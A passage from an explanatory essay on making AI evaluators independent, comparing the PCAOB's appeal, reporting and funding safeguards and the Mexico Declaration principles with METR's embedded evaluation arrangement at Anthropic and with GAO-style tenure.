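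The PCAOB must explain a disciplinary sanction in writing, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Requiring written reasons is the safeguard that would help a small AI auditor most, because it makes a political motive harder for officials to hide. Writing the reasons takes the regulator some time. An auditor that can't work during a long appeal may still go out of business.

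The law requires the PCAOB to report on its inspections of audit firms, but criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly, but clients may not learn of a weakness while it exists. If an AI evaluator's findings were withheld for a similar period, the model could be out of use before they were published.

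State boards license accountants, while the PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, so a firm that lost its PCAOB registration could still work for private companies. AI auditors would benefit from a similar division of approval among several authorities, although too many would let weak auditors look for the most lenient one.

None of these safeguards can stop a legislature from abolishing the body. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have closed the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Senators dropped the proposal because the Senate's parliamentarian advised that it didn't qualify for the process that lets budget measures pass by a simple majority. Supporters of abolition argued that the PCAOB duplicated the SEC's work and cost too much, while opponents feared the loss of specialist inspectors. A new AI regulator would have fewer experienced staff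 and fewer allies to defend it than the PCAOB did.

### The Mexico Declaration

INTOSAI, the international organisation of public bodies that audit governments, adopted eight principles for their independence in the 2007 Mexico Declaration. The principles cover bodies such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the UK's National Audit Office, so they apply to the PCAOB or an AI evaluator only by analogy.

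| Principle | PCAOB | METR embedded at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An effective legal framework | Federal statute, which the House voted to repeal in part | Voluntary agreement |
| Independent leaders with secure tenure and legal immunity | Five-year terms, but the SEC can remove members at will | METR chooses its leaders; they have no special immunity |
| A broad mandate and full discretion | Statutory mandate; the SEC must approve its standards | Depends on the agreement with Anthropic |
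| Unrestricted access to information | Can demand records from registered firms | Employee-like, with stated exclusions |
| A right and duty to report | Statutory duty | METR will publish its risk assessments, but no law requires it |
| Freedom over the content, timing and publication of reports | Some criticisms stay private | No veto by Anthropic, but some required redactions |
| Effective follow-up of recommendations | Firms have 12 months to fix quality-control problems before publication | No legal duty on Anthropic to act |
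| Financial and managerial autonomy, with enough resources | Compulsory fees, but the SEC approves the budget | Donor funding; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space |

METR is further from government control than the PCAOB, because no official appoints its leaders or approves its budget. But it depends on Anthropic for both access and any response to its findings. A statute could guarantee access for embedded evaluators and require developers to answer their recommendations, but the legislature would then have to decide who appoints the evaluators.

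National audit offices avoid some of the PCAOB's problems because they answer to the legislature instead of the executive. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. In Britain, the Comptroller and Auditor General serves for ten years and leaves early only by resigning or after a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

The US Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the law. A body modelled on the GAO could therefore have unusually secure leadership while examining frontier developers and publishing its findings, but Congress could not also let it license AI auditors or penalise developers.
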